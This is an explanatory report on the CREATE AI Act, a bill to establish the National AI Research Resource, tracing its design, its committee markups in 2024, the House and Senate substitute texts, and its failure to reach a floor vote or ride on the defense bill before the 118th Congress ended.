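# The CREATE AI Act in the 118th Congress (2023–2024) and why it did not become law

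## What the bill proposed and where it came from

The CREATE AI Act was a bipartisan bill in the 118th United States Congress (2023–2024) to set up the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared national pool of computing power, data, software and training for researchers and students. One committee in each chamber approved the bill in 2024, but neither chamber held a floor vote, and it expired when the Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

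### How a bill moves through Congress

The CREATE AI Act had two companion bills, H.R. 5077 in the House and S. 2714 in the Senate. Sponsors often introduce companion bills, which have the same text, so that both chambers can work on it at the same time. Both chambers must pass the same text before a bill can go to the president.

Each new bill goes to a committee, and most never leave it. If the chair takes up a bill, the committee holds a markup, a meeting where members offer amendments and vote. One common amendment is the substitute, which replaces the entire text. A committee that approves a bill "orders" it reported, but the bill reaches the full chamber only when the committee formally reports it, which may happen months later or not at all. The Senate Commerce Committee ordered S. 2714 reported, with a substitute, on 31 July 2024 but did not report it until 17 December, according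 to the bill's official record on GovInfo, the federal government's publications site. The bill then joined the Senate's calendar, the list of bills ready for the floor, as number 721. The House Science Committee ordered H.R. 5077 reported on 11 September 2024, and that is the last action on its record.

A bill on the calendar may never get a vote. Floor time in the Senate is scarce, and most uncontroversial bills pass there by unanimous consent, which means a senator asks for the bill to pass and nobody objects. If anyone objects, the majority leader must decide whether to spend days debating the bill and, usually, seek 60 votes to end debate. The House can pass bills quickly under suspension of the rules, which limits debate but requires the support of two-thirds of the members voting. Sponsors can also try to attach a small bill to a must-pass bill, one that Congress can hardly let fail.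 They usually choose the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy bill. If a bill has not become law when the two-year Congress ends, it lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it and start over.

An authorization is a law that creates a program and may set how much an agency can spend on it. An appropriation is a separate law, written by different committees, that provides the money. Congress can authorize a program and never fund it. An agency can also start work under its existing powers and budget, as the National Science Foundation (NSF) did in January 2024 with a pilot of the NAIRR.

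### The price of AI research and the Task Force

The NAIRR was an answer to the cost of computing and data. Estimates of the cost of training one frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced general-purpose systems, ran from $5 million to $200 million in 2023, according to the American Action Forum's *CREATE AI Act of 2023*, an analysis by a center-right think tank. It also cited a forecast of $500 million by 2030. Universities had nothing like that to spend. A fact sheet from the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich, *CREATE AI Act of 2023*, put the NSF's money for AI research in fiscal 2023 at $700 million, while companies such as Google and Meta were investing tens of billions a year in research and development. (The comparison is rough, because the corporate figure covers research of every kind.)

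A congressional aide gave Fox News a second reason, saying that the profit motive will shape AI systems if only the richest companies can build them. The aide compared the NAIRR to the Hubble telescope, which astronomers from many institutions could request time on.

Congress had already passed a more modest version of the proposal. As Mintz's *The National AI Research Resource and the CREATE AI Act* (2023) recounts, Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, introduced a bill in June 2020 to create a task force that would study whether and how to build a national AI research resource. Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, sponsored the Senate version, following a recommendation by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body. Lawmakers folded the task force bill into the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which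 became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the NDAA for fiscal 2021. In August 2023, Mintz, a law firm that follows AI policy for its clients, thought the CREATE AI Act might also pass as part of a larger AI package.

The NAIRR Task Force started work in June 2021 with 12 members, drawn equally from academia, government and private organizations. They held 11 public meetings and consulted 65 experts. Their final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), described an "access divide" between researchers at well-funded companies and universities and everyone else. The members argued that this divide narrows the range of people in the field and of the ideas they try.

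Under the task force's plan, a single agency, preferably the NSF, would administer the NAIRR, and a committee of several agencies would steer it. An independent operator would run it day to day, but outside providers would own most of the machines, as Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* (2023) noted. Researchers would reach the machines through one portal. They could get computing time from a federal agency's quota or apply to the operator for peer review, with one track for small start-up projects and another for large ones.

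The Task Force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Most of this, $2.25 billion, would buy computing and other resources in three rounds of $750 million, two years apart, so that old equipment would not limit the system. The operator would need $55–65 million a year, and outside evaluation another $5 million. The average annual budget, a little over $430 million, would have paid for about two frontier training runs at the top of the 2023 price range and nothing else. The Task Force wanted the NAIRR to support some resource-intensive training, but the budget makes more sense as a way to give many researchers moderate amounts of computing than as a way to compete with the largest companies.

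### The text as introduced

Eshoo and Heinrich's bill, the *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023), followed this blueprint closely. It would have given the NSF director one year from enactment to establish the NAIRR and would have divided control of it among three bodies.

The first was a steering subcommittee of federal agencies under the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Its members would approve the operating plan, request the budget, define performance measures and check results against them at least once a year. The second was a Program Management Office inside the NSF, with at least three full-time employees, to oversee daily functions. This office would hold a competition to choose the third body, the Operating Entity. This nongovernmental organization or consortium would do most of the work, including maintaining the portal, hiring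 specialists, drafting policies and training new users. The office would review the operator's performance every year and could end the agreement and pick another. Advisory committees with members from government, industry, academia and public interest groups would advise the office and the operator.

As far as appropriations allowed, the NAIRR had to offer four kinds of resource:

- Computing, both on site and in the cloud, including access to public cloud providers, an open-source software environment and a programming interface to AI models.
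- Data, including curated datasets, repositories that bidders would compete to supply, and a commons where researchers could share data, code and models. Officials would also explore whether users could have access to federal statistics.
- Education, which covered teaching materials, technical training, user support and outreach to groups historically underrepresented in science and engineering.
- Testbeds, meaning facilities in which researchers can measure and evaluate AI systems. The operator would arrange access together with the National Institute of Standards and Technology and compile a catalog of open ones.

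Researchers, educators and students could use these resources if they worked in the United States and belonged to an American university, nonprofit, federal agency or federally funded research center. Small businesses qualified only if they had already received federal funding, such as a small-business research grant. The directors of the NSF and OSTP could add further categories. Anyone employed by, or acting for, the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea was ineligible. This clause did not by itself exclude Chinese or Iranian citizens studying at American universities, because it was based on whom a person worked or acted for.

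The bill would have let the operator charge fees, which could differ between types of user. If it charged them, it would have had to keep a free tier and could have billed users at cost for anything beyond that.

The bill set specific rules on privacy and ethics. It required the NSF office to review applications and to set up a process for auditing both the NAIRR's resources and the research done with them, on matters that included privacy, civil rights, safety and security. The office also had to reserve a "significant percentage" of each year's computing, which the bill did not define, for projects on those topics or others in the public interest, and to consider such projects first when demand exceeded supply. All users and staff would have to meet minimum security requirements in line with the federal government's standard cybersecurity framework, and officials could add stricter tiers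 for riskier material. The operator also had to name a senior person responsible for research security, the set of federal rules against improper foreign influence on publicly funded science. These provisions gave the NAIRR no authority over companies, and a spokesman for Heinrich told Fox News that the proposal had no regulatory component.

The bill as introduced did not specify any funding, and it left out the Task Force's $2.6 billion estimate. Dollar figures entered the text only during committee work in 2024. The spokesman told Fox News that the bill did not endorse the estimate, which the outlet reported as about $440 million a year, but that the estimate gave a "useful sense of scale". Heinrich's office expected the money to come through the yearly appropriations process, mostly to the NSF, under the $1 billion a year that the National AI Initiative Act had already authorized for the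 agency's AI work. Omitting a sum had a clear advantage for the sponsors, since members could support the idea without voting for a specific amount, but it also meant that enactment alone would not have paid for any computing hardware.

### Sponsors and supporters

Heinrich introduced S. 2714 on 27 July 2023 with fellow Democrat Cory Booker of New Jersey and Republicans Todd Young of Indiana and Mike Rounds of South Dakota. H.R. 5077 followed in the House on 28 July. Its backers were Eshoo, Michael McCaul of Texas, Don Beyer of Virginia and Jay Obernolte of California, according to the announcement from Booker's office. They were the co-chairs and vice chairs of the Congressional AI Caucus, as FedScoop's *Lawmakers introduce bipartisan bill to create a federal AI research resource* reported.

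Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, also cosponsored the bill. BillTrack50's *US HR5077* lists her among the 69 House sponsors but gives no joining dates. She does not appear in the announcement or in FedScoop's report, so it is uncertain whether she was an original cosponsor or signed on later.

The House version gained many more cosponsors than the Senate version. ProPublica's *H.R.5077* at one point showed 55 House cosponsors, 47 of them Democrats. The American Institute of Physics page *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act* gives a final total of 68, with 56 Democrats and 12 Republicans. The New Democrat Coalition, a group of centrist House Democrats, also included the bill in its *NDC AI Endorsement Slate*. In the Senate, nobody joined the original four. Cosponsorship is weak evidence either way, because members give up almost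 nothing by signing on and a bill can pass the Senate with a single sponsor. Still, most of the "bipartisan" support in the House came from Democrats, while Republicans controlled the chamber, and the Senate list gives no sign of a campaign to sign up colleagues.

The bill had broad support outside Congress. According to Mintz, representatives of Yale, Princeton, Stanford, Microsoft, IBM and Google had signed an open letter on 19 July, before the bill was public, urging congressional leaders to establish and fund the NAIRR. The sponsors' announcement also named as supporters the AI developer Anthropic, the trade groups TechNet and the Information Technology Industry Council, and former members of the National Security Commission, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The director of the NSF, who stood to run the program, also welcomed the bill. Heinrich's list of supporters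 included the Texas Advanced Computing Center, a university supercomputing site. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 5077, the Create AI Act* (2023) lists OpenAI and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group for AI safety legislation, among the endorsers.

NewMexico.AI, a small company, endorsed the bill in the announcement, saying that it could not afford the servers to train new models for its clients and that the NAIRR would give it that computing power. But under the bill's eligibility rules, the company would have qualified only if it had already received federal funding or if the two directors had decided to admit firms like it.

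### Early criticisms of the design

In a September 2023 analysis, the American Action Forum supported the bill's aim but doubted its administrative structure. Its main complaint was that too many bodies had a say, so purchases and decisions about who gets computing time could stall. The bill's text supports this concern. Even to set up a process for procuring new resources, the head of the NSF office would have had to act through the operator's director, in coordination with the steering subcommittee and any relevant advisory committee. The Forum also argued that OSTP has experience coordinating agencies and the NSF has experience managing grants to universities, so it is reasonable to give each the part it does well. That is a fair defense of involving two agencies, but a weaker defense of the further layers of consultation.

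The Forum also worried about diversity requirements. The Task Force had recommended building diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility into every aspect of the NAIRR. The Forum argued that officials might block useful work if they read this as requiring research products to pass a test of equal impact across groups, and that preferences in granting access might conflict with the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against affirmative action in college admissions. The bill asked for much less than the Task Force's report. It called for better access for underrepresented groups and outreach to them, but included no quota or equal-impact test, and Heinrich's office described the allocation of computing time as merit-based. The Forum's objection was to how administrators might apply a vague mandate, and clearer drafting could have addressed it.

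Funding was also a concern. Resources would come partly from the budgets of several agencies, so a researcher's project could depend on which agency was paying and how much Congress gave it that year. The Forum pointed out that some members of Congress wanted to cut nondefense spending, and that agencies with larger budgets might gain undue influence over whose research went ahead. The sponsors pointed to the NSF's existing authorization of $1 billion a year. This is not very reassuring, given that the NSF had received $700 million for AI research in fiscal 2023. The Task Force's plan would have cost about three-fifths of that $700 million each year, though spread over several agencies. The sponsors' reply to this objection was weaker than their replies to the Forum's others, and redesigning the committees would not have solved the problem.

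The computing clause could also have sent public money to the large technology companies whose dominance of AI research the program was meant to reduce. It required access to public cloud providers, and the biggest of those are large technology companies. Microsoft, Google and IBM all sell cloud computing, and all three backed the NAIRR. But the clause also required on-premises machines, and the Task Force wanted conventional servers and high-performance computing alongside the cloud, from providers selected through federal funding competitions. University supercomputing centers could have competed for that money too. Renting computing capacity also gets researchers onto current hardware sooner than building it does. The bill set neither a maximum commercial share nor a minimum for public facilities, so the balance would have depended on the officials who ran the competitions.

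## How two committees changed and approved the bill

### Delays in the Senate

The Senate Commerce Committee took a year to vote on S. 2714. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the committee, put it on the agenda for 1 May 2024 along with five other bills, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Commerce Sets Wednesday Spectrum and National Security Act Markup* (2024). One was the Future of AI Innovation Act, Cantwell and Young's bill to establish in law the AI Safety Institute, a part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology that developed tests for advanced AI models and voluntary guidelines. Another was Cantwell's 108-page draft spectrum bill, which would have restored the Federal Communications Commission's power to auction radio frequencies and funded a program that helped households pay for internet access.

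The committee then took all six bills off the agenda, according to the Benton Institute's *Executive Session* (2024). Axios' *Senate Commerce scheduling delays tech action* (2024) attributed the delay to a bill reauthorizing the Federal Aviation Administration, which the committee was also handling. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that a markup of several AI bills, including this one, was planned for 22 May, but a committee spokesperson said that nothing was scheduled yet, and the committee never gave formal notice of a session.

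By June a dispute over the spectrum bill was delaying the committee's work on the AI bills. Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, opposed the spectrum bill and had a competing one with John Thune of South Dakota. A Senate aide told Axios that Republicans were disappointed by a spectrum deal between the Commerce and Defense departments and were slowing the committee down. Cruz answered that the chair controls the markup schedule. He and two Republican colleagues also blamed Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. Schumer's spokeswoman said he wanted the AI bills, which were part of the Senate roadmap, out of committee as quickly as possible. On 17 June the committee postponed the spectrum markup for the fourth time, and Cantwell blamed Cruz, according to Axios' *Commerce delays spectrum markup again* (2024).

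Young told Axios that the spectrum talks had held up his AI bills. His account deserves some weight because he belonged to Cruz's party but had written one of the delayed bills with Cantwell. Nobody in these reports blamed the delay on a dispute over the CREATE AI Act. The bill was delayed three months in an election year because it shared a committee, and at first an agenda, with more contentious legislation.

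### The Senate vote

The committee finally met on 31 July, with 33 bills to consider. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, moved to approve S. 2714 with a substitute by Young and one amendment by Cruz, whose contents nobody described. Cruz offered a second amendment, which the committee rejected. A senator then asked for a roll call, and the committee approved the bill 19–7. It was the only bill that day with a roll call on its final approval, according to the committee's published results (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

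All 14 members on the Democratic side voted yes, so five of the 13 Republicans must have joined them. Forbes' video of the session shows six Republicans voting no: Cruz, Deb Fischer of Nebraska, Dan Sullivan of Alaska, Ted Budd of North Carolina, Eric Schmitt of Missouri and Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming. The clerk counted a seventh no, but it is unclear who cast it. Only Cruz and Cantwell spoke about the bill before the vote, so the other opponents' reasons are unknown.

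The roll call put seven senators on record against the CREATE AI Act, and any one of them could later have blocked its passage by unanimous consent. The vote does not prove that the act was the least popular AI bill of the day. Cruz attacked the Future of AI Innovation Act at much greater length, but that bill passed by voice vote, which leaves no record of who opposed it.

### Cruz's objections

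Cruz made his general case in an opening statement, which the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He argued that the American economy had outgrown the European Union's because the United States had let entrepreneurs build the internet with little interference, while European governments had micromanaged their technology companies. He thought the committee was now taking the first steps toward the European model.

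Cruz also described regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage. He said wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud the new bureaucracy, which protects them from smaller competitors. He added that private individuals had developed AI "all without the government's help", and he mocked the idea that it now needed such help to succeed. He wanted "incremental and targeted" laws and cited the Take It Down Act, his bill with Klobuchar against publishing fake explicit images of real people.

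Cantwell answered that the bills would support American companies and researchers without burdening them. She said that China and other countries were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and that Congress should respond with partnerships between government and industry. She added that the Future of AI Innovation Act placed no new requirements on companies. She also disputed Cruz's account of the internet's history, attributing American leadership to standards that government and industry had set together.

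Cruz did not mention the CREATE AI Act in his statement, and most of it fits that bill poorly. The bill imposed no rules on AI companies. Cruz said later in the session that only one AI bill on the agenda, Thune and Klobuchar's Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, contemplated mandatory standards. The charge of regulatory capture fits slightly better, since large technology companies endorsed the NAIRR and some of them could have sold it cloud computing. But giving computing power to universities and small businesses would be unlikely to shield those companies from competition.

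His complaint about government help does apply to the bill, because the NAIRR was a form of government help. The complaint is doubtful as history, given how much the NSF already spent on AI research. But a senator who held it as a principle would have a reason to vote against the bill however carefully the sponsors drafted it.

Most of Cruz's amendments concerned other bills. On the eve of the markup, Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) reported that he had filed dozens, including one to replace the whole text of the Future of AI Innovation Act. At the session he called up three amendments to that bill:

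- A ban on requiring environmental or climate assessments for AI failed 12–14.
- A repeal of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI also failed 12–14. Cantwell objected that none of the bills before the committee contained the order.
- A requirement that Congress approve any agreement with a foreign government on regulating private-sector AI failed 11–15, with Young voting against it.

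Cruz lost every amendment to an AI bill that he put to a separate vote, including one to narrow the Thune–Klobuchar bill, but won the ones that the managers had accepted beforehand. This is why Axios' *Senate Commerce approves AI and telecom bills* (2024) could correctly report that several of his amendments failed, while Transformer, a newsletter on AI, correctly reported that several passed. Klobuchar's motion to approve the Future of AI Innovation Act included two Cruz amendments, which the committee adopted along with the bill. One of these is presumably the amendment that Transformer quoted, which would have barred federal agencies from calling for AI systems "designed in an equitable way" or for equity assessments. In the Forbes video, Klobuchar's motions include eight Cruz amendments across four AI bills.

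His one stated objection to the CREATE AI Act itself was about data. His amendment would have barred the government from putting "taxpayer data", by which he seems to have meant data about any American and not just tax records, into the NAIRR without the person's written consent. It would also have barred the government from buying the data from brokers to get around that rule. Without the amendment, he said, federal agencies could transfer such data into a massive repository and use it to track and regulate citizens. Cantwell replied that the bill allowed only publicly available, anonymized data and that consumers had already consented. She warned that the amendment would hold back medical research using datasets from the National Institutes of Health. The amendment failed 12–14.

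Neither of them described the bill accurately. Under Young's substitute, as published by the U.S. Congress, officials would only have explored ways to give users federal statistical data, including through an existing application process. A statistical agency would have handled any audit of that data, and the NSF would have had to comply with existing privacy law. These terms would not have given anyone a license to track citizens, but the substitute did not require data to be public or anonymized, and it let agencies contribute "resources", which included datasets. Cruz had therefore found a real gap, which a sentence requiring anonymization could have narrowed. His remedy was much more drastic. If it covered anonymized records, researchers would have needed written consent from every person in a dataset, which is hardly possible for millions of health records.

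### The House markup

The House Science Committee approved nine AI bills on 11 September 2024, including the CREATE AI Act (H.R. 5077). The act passed by voice vote with amendments, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*. The committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, said in a committee statement that the bills would keep the country competitive "without burdensome or unnecessary regulations". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had written to the committee in favor of the bill, and had called on Congress the year before to authorize and fund the NAIRR.

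The committee adopted a substitute by Zoe Lofgren of California, its senior Democrat. Her text, the House Science Committee Democrats' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 5077* (2024), authorized $430 million a year for the NSF to run the NAIRR from fiscal 2025 through fiscal 2030, a total of $2.58 billion.

Lofgren's total is within about 1 percent of the NAIRR Task Force's $2.6 billion over six years, but the spending pattern differs because the Task Force wanted to buy equipment in large rounds every two years. One $750 million round, plus two years of operating and evaluation costs, would have taken $870–890 million, while two years of Lofgren's funding would have provided $860 million. The authorization therefore nearly covered the plan, although the NSF would have had to spread out each round of purchases or carry money over between years.

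A Republican-led committee approved a Democrat's text that authorized the full cost of the Task Force's plan. This is better evidence of Republican support than the House cosponsor list, but a voice vote does not show how many members agreed, and approving an authorization does not oblige members to fund it.

### The three texts compared

Young and Lofgren each replaced the entire bill, and they changed it in different directions.

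| | As introduced, July 2023 | Young's Senate substitute | Lofgren's House substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | No sum | No sum; the NSF may keep user fees | $430 million a year for fiscal 2025–2030; the NSF may keep user fees |
| Start | Within a year of enactment | Within a year of enactment | If the NSF director judges the pilot successful and money is available; no deadline |
| Governance | Steering subcommittee under OSTP, an NSF office and an outside operator | NSF office and outside operator; no steering subcommittee | Steering subcommittee with three co-chairs, the NSF director and an outside operator |
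| Eligible users | Researchers, educators and students at US institutions; federal agencies; some small businesses | Adds Congress and agencies of the legislative and judicial branches | Nearly as introduced; names US territories explicitly |
| Foreign exclusions | People working for the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | Same as introduced | People working for any "foreign country of concern" or "foreign entity of concern" |
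| Research security | A 2021 presidential memorandum; the operator names a responsible person | Same as introduced | Research security provisions in two existing laws; no named person |
| Priority for ethics and safety projects | Mandatory, with a "significant percentage" of computing | None | Optional, with no reserved share |
| End date | None | None | None for the program; authorized sums stop after fiscal 2030 |

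The biggest disagreement over governance was about who would control the NSF. Young removed the steering subcommittee and gave its say over the operating plan and budget to the NSF office, which would only have had to consult other agencies on the budget. He also made the advisory committees optional. These changes largely addressed the American Action Forum's complaint that too many bodies had a say.

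Lofgren kept the subcommittee but weakened it. Its members would have reviewed the budget and made recommendations on the operating plan, and the NSF director would have shared the chair with the director of OSTP and a representative of another agency, who would change each year. She also dropped the requirement for a separate NSF office and made the director responsible for the program. Both substitutes therefore gave the NSF more power over the NAIRR and the White House less. They still differed on whether the other agencies needed a formal committee of their own. The practical argument for one was that the NAIRR was supposed to draw on those agencies' machines and money, and Lofgren's text expressly authorized the subcommittee's members to contribute both.

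The original bill gave preference to research on safety, privacy and other questions of public interest. Young's substitute in the Senate deleted that preference, and Lofgren's in the House allowed but did not require the NSF to favor such projects when demand for computing exceeded supply. Both substitutes still called for reviews of applications and audits of research, covering privacy, civil rights, safety and security. The bill would therefore have kept some checks on how people used the NAIRR but would no longer have guaranteed a share of the computing to researchers studying questions of public interest.

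Lofgren's condition on the start date might have caused problems. The NSF director, who ran the pilot, would also have decided whether it had succeeded, with no criteria or deadline for the decision. A director could have approved the full program at once or delayed it indefinitely, depending on their view of it. Lofgren's text also identified the pilot by reference to Biden's executive order, and Cruz had predicted in July that Donald Trump would rescind that order on his first day if elected. Rescinding it would not necessarily have ended the pilot, but the law would then have depended on a program defined by a rescinded order.

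Lofgren's version could exclude more users with foreign ties. A "foreign entity of concern" can be a company or other organization, so a researcher employed by one could be ineligible even without working for a foreign government. Young's version kept the original list of four governments. It also added a policy of encouraging open-source software for running the NAIRR and for the tools researchers built with it. Lofgren's version had no such clause, but under it the NSF would have had to reach out to schools and seek donated resources from companies and other partners.

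To send a bill to the president, the chambers would have had to settle these differences, or one would have had to accept the other's text. Committee staff could probably have worked out most of them, including the foreign exclusions and the steering subcommittee. Funding would have been harder to settle, because Lofgren's version committed the House to $430 million and Young's version specified no amount. Negotiators could have dropped the $430 million and relied on the NSF's existing authorization for AI work, as Heinrich's office had suggested in 2023, but that would have removed the House committee's most important addition. They would also have had to choose between a program with a one-year deadline and one that might never start.

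### The formal record

On the day of the Senate markup, Axios wrote that the approved bills were set up for floor action in September. But the committee did not formally report S. 2714 until 17 December, 139 days after approving it. The bill reached the Senate calendar with 17 days left in the Congress.

Cantwell reported the bill "without written report", according to the GovInfo record. A written report usually explains a bill and includes a cost estimate. This committee normally reported bills without one, so its absence here does not suggest haste or neglect. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Legislative Activities Report* (2025) counts six written reports for the two-year Congress, in which the committee reported or gave up control of 60 bills.

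The House Science Committee never formally reported H.R. 5077, so the only version of the bill that authorized any money did not reach the House calendar.

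## The search for a floor vote or a larger bill to carry it

### The cost of one objection

By mid-September 2024 a committee in each chamber had approved the CREATE AI Act, and its sponsors needed a way to bring it to the Senate floor. The quickest was unanimous consent, which takes minutes but which any senator can block. Before a leader asks for consent, staff check with every Senate office, and a senator who plans to object can tell them privately. This is called a hold, and it usually keeps a bill off the floor. Holds often don't appear in a bill's official record, so it is unclear from the record whether anyone placed one on the CREATE AI Act. If anyone did, it was most likely one of the seven senators who had voted against the bill in July.

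A senator who objects this way cannot kill a bill but can make it take up much more floor time. Cloture, the formal process for ending debate, is slow. In December 2024, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer filed cloture on two labor board nominees on a Monday night and scheduled the first votes for Wednesday (Congressional Record, 2024). Legislation takes longer than nominations. Senators can debate for up to 30 hours after a successful cloture vote, and the leader may have to go through the process twice, first to take up the bill and then to finish it. An opponent could use up most of a week this way.

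The sponsors might have found the 60 votes. The Democratic caucus had 51 members, so they needed nine Republicans. Five had voted for the bill in committee, and Mike Rounds, a sponsor who was not on that committee, was a sixth supporter. Lack of time was the bigger problem. Just after the election, Axios counted 24 legislative days left in the year and expected Democrats to spend them mainly on confirming President Biden's judges. Mangas, Bass and Frelinghuysen (2024), in *Legislation Most Likely To Pass In Lame Duck Session*, counted 25 judicial nominations waiting for the floor. Schumer had good reason to put the judges first. Democrats could confirm them with a simple majority, which they were about to lose, whereas the sponsors of a research bill could try again in the next Congress.

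Speaker Mike Johnson and the other Republican leaders controlled the House schedule and could have brought up H.R. 5077 under suspension of the rules. They had time for technology bills they cared about. In September the House passed several China-related bills, including one on export controls, with strong bipartisan support. But a House vote would not have removed an objection in the Senate.

Attaching the CREATE AI Act to a must-pass bill could have avoided both problems. The larger bill would get floor time anyway, and a senator who disliked one part would have to oppose the whole bill. But getting the Act included was hard, because anyone whose agreement the negotiators needed could keep a provision out.

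### The Senate roadmap

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group (Schumer, Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young) gave the bill its most prominent endorsement on 15 May 2024, in its 31-page roadmap, *Driving the U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The roadmap followed nine private "AI Insight Forums", where senators heard from more than 150 experts, according to *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024).

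The four senators included the NAIRR among their funding priorities. They called for "passing the CREATE AI Act (S. 2714)," funding the NAIRR as part of a government-wide AI research effort, and expanding it so that researchers in all 50 states could take part. Overall, they wanted at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI. The $430 million a year that the House Science Committee later approved for the NAIRR would have been about 1.3 percent of that.

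None of this was binding. The roadmap was a statement by four senators, the Senate did not vote on it, and the committees that write spending bills were free to ignore its target. It also showed less new support than its prominence suggests, because Heinrich, Young and Rounds already sponsored the bill and only Schumer was new.

Schumer mattered because he could press committee chairs to act and decide which bills got floor time. But he could not withdraw another senator's objection, and neither Ted Cruz nor any Republican leader had helped write the roadmap. Schumer had also chosen to work through the committees. He said that month that the Senate would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan" and that committees would turn the roadmap into separate bills. The CREATE AI Act then waited another eleven weeks for its markup.

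### Talks on an AI package

By October, Schumer was trying to assemble a package after all. Politico's *Congressional leaders negotiating potential lame-duck deal to address AI concerns* reported that he had started private talks with leaders of both parties, hoping to pass a bill between the November election and the new Congress. Bloomberg Law's *Year-end AI bill gains steam, but Congress has challenges ahead* (2024) identified the other leaders as Johnson, Senate Minority Leader Mitch McConnell and House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries. They had not settled the package's contents, but would probably attach it to the defense bill or a government funding bill.

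The CREATE AI Act was a natural candidate. On election day, Axios' *AI regulation faces tough path post election* (2024) listed it among the research bills lawmakers would focus on, along with the Future of AI Innovation Act and a bill on AI at the Department of Energy. Harder subjects, such as bias, copyright and lost jobs, would wait until the next year. A person familiar with the talks said they were going well. Johnson had earlier told Axios that he was very wary of "red tape" that could stifle AI development, but the CREATE AI Act imposed none on companies.

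Six days later, Mangas and colleagues at the law firm Greenberg Traurig grouped the lame-duck session's legislation by its chances of passing. They put the AI package under "may pass", below government funding and the NDAA but above the farm bill and online privacy. The first two bills they listed as possible parts of the package were the CREATE AI Act and the bill to put the AI Safety Institute into law. Both had cleared committees in both chambers.

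By then Republicans had won the presidency and the Senate and were about to keep the House. Politico had warned in October that some members might hold off if they expected a change of control to give them more leverage. Axios now made the same point about Republicans, who could wait a few weeks and write the bills themselves. But an aide to the House Republican leadership told Axios that negotiators were still discussing which AI measures to put in the NDAA, and Axios named the House Science Committee's September bills, "such as the CREATE AI Act", as top contenders.

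Other supporters were putting more effort into the AI Safety Institute. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who helped introduce the CREATE AI Act, told NOTUS (*Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*) that writing the institute into law was one of his main priorities. He was "highly confident" that at least part of the bill to do so would move, through the NDAA or otherwise. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, was more doubtful. He said Republicans never wanted to support anything that might cost money or be portrayed as regulation. He had some hope for the Science Committee's bills, though he thought AI legislation without new money was "just noise". His point about money also applied to the CREATE AI Act.

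### The defense bill

The law that created the NAIRR Task Force had passed as part of the NDAA four years earlier, so the sponsors had a precedent. But the CREATE AI Act was missing from the versions that negotiators started with. On 20 September the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee, Democrat Jack Reed and Republican Roger Wicker, filed a package of 93 amendments to the Senate's version. *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* (2024), the law firm Akin's survey of the AI provisions in that package, the Senate committee's bill and the House-passed bill, lists nothing that would have established the NAIRR. Negotiators could still add the act to the final text, but only if the leaders handling the bill agreed.

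Engine, an advocacy group for startups, reported in its *Startup News Digest 12/06/24* (2024) that the CREATE AI Act had been on the list for possible attachment to the NDAA but now seemed likely to be left out. The next day, 7 December, lawmakers released the final NDAA text, which did not include the bill. Axios reported that the AI package Johnson and Schumer had been working on "didn't materialize". The House passed the NDAA 281–140 on 11 December, and the Senate passed it 85–14 on 18 December.

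Many other bills with support in both parties were also left out, including the reauthorization of the National Quantum Initiative, which House Science Committee leaders badly wanted. E&E News' *House passes $895B NDAA with energy, environment provisions* lists a Coast Guard authorization, a public lands package and permitting reform for energy projects as other omissions. Because so many bills were left out, the omission of the CREATE AI Act is not by itself evidence of a particular objection to the NAIRR.

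Johnson may have wanted a narrower defense bill. The Office of Speaker Johnson (2024) praised the final text for refocusing the military "on its core mission". Some House Republicans had complained about unrelated additions before. In the 2023 debate on the previous NDAA, one recalled, according to the Congressional Record, that the party had promised single-subject bills and adopted a rule requiring amendments to be relevant to the bill.

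Still, the leaders did not apply that principle strictly in 2024. According to Axios, the final NDAA authorized up to $500 million for regional technology hubs and more than $3 billion to replace Chinese-made equipment in American telecommunications networks. Neither was mainly a military program, and the second cost more than the six-year NAIRR plan. A provision could therefore be both civilian and expensive and still be included.

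The NDAA included a provision similar to the NAIRR, but for the military. The September package had proposed a Defense Department program to provide high-performance computing for military AI, on the department's own machines or through commercial classified clouds. The final law kept a computing infrastructure provision, according to National Law Review's *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025). Congress left out the NAIRR itself, which would have provided shared computing for universities and small businesses.

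### The spending bill

The other possible route was a government funding bill. Congress had to pass one by 20 December, when temporary funding ran out, to avoid a shutdown. Seamus Dowdall of the National Association of Counties wrote that Johnson and Schumer had indicated they would try to attach AI bills to a funding deal or the NDAA (*Congress makes incremental progress on AI policy*).

A government funding bill was always a less promising vehicle than the NDAA. Mangas and colleagues noted in November that Johnson opposed combining the year's 12 appropriations bills into one, a large deal that could have carried an AI package. They thought he might prefer another temporary funding extension so that the new Republican majorities could write the full bills. Axios called the NDAA the only driving force for AI action for the same reason.

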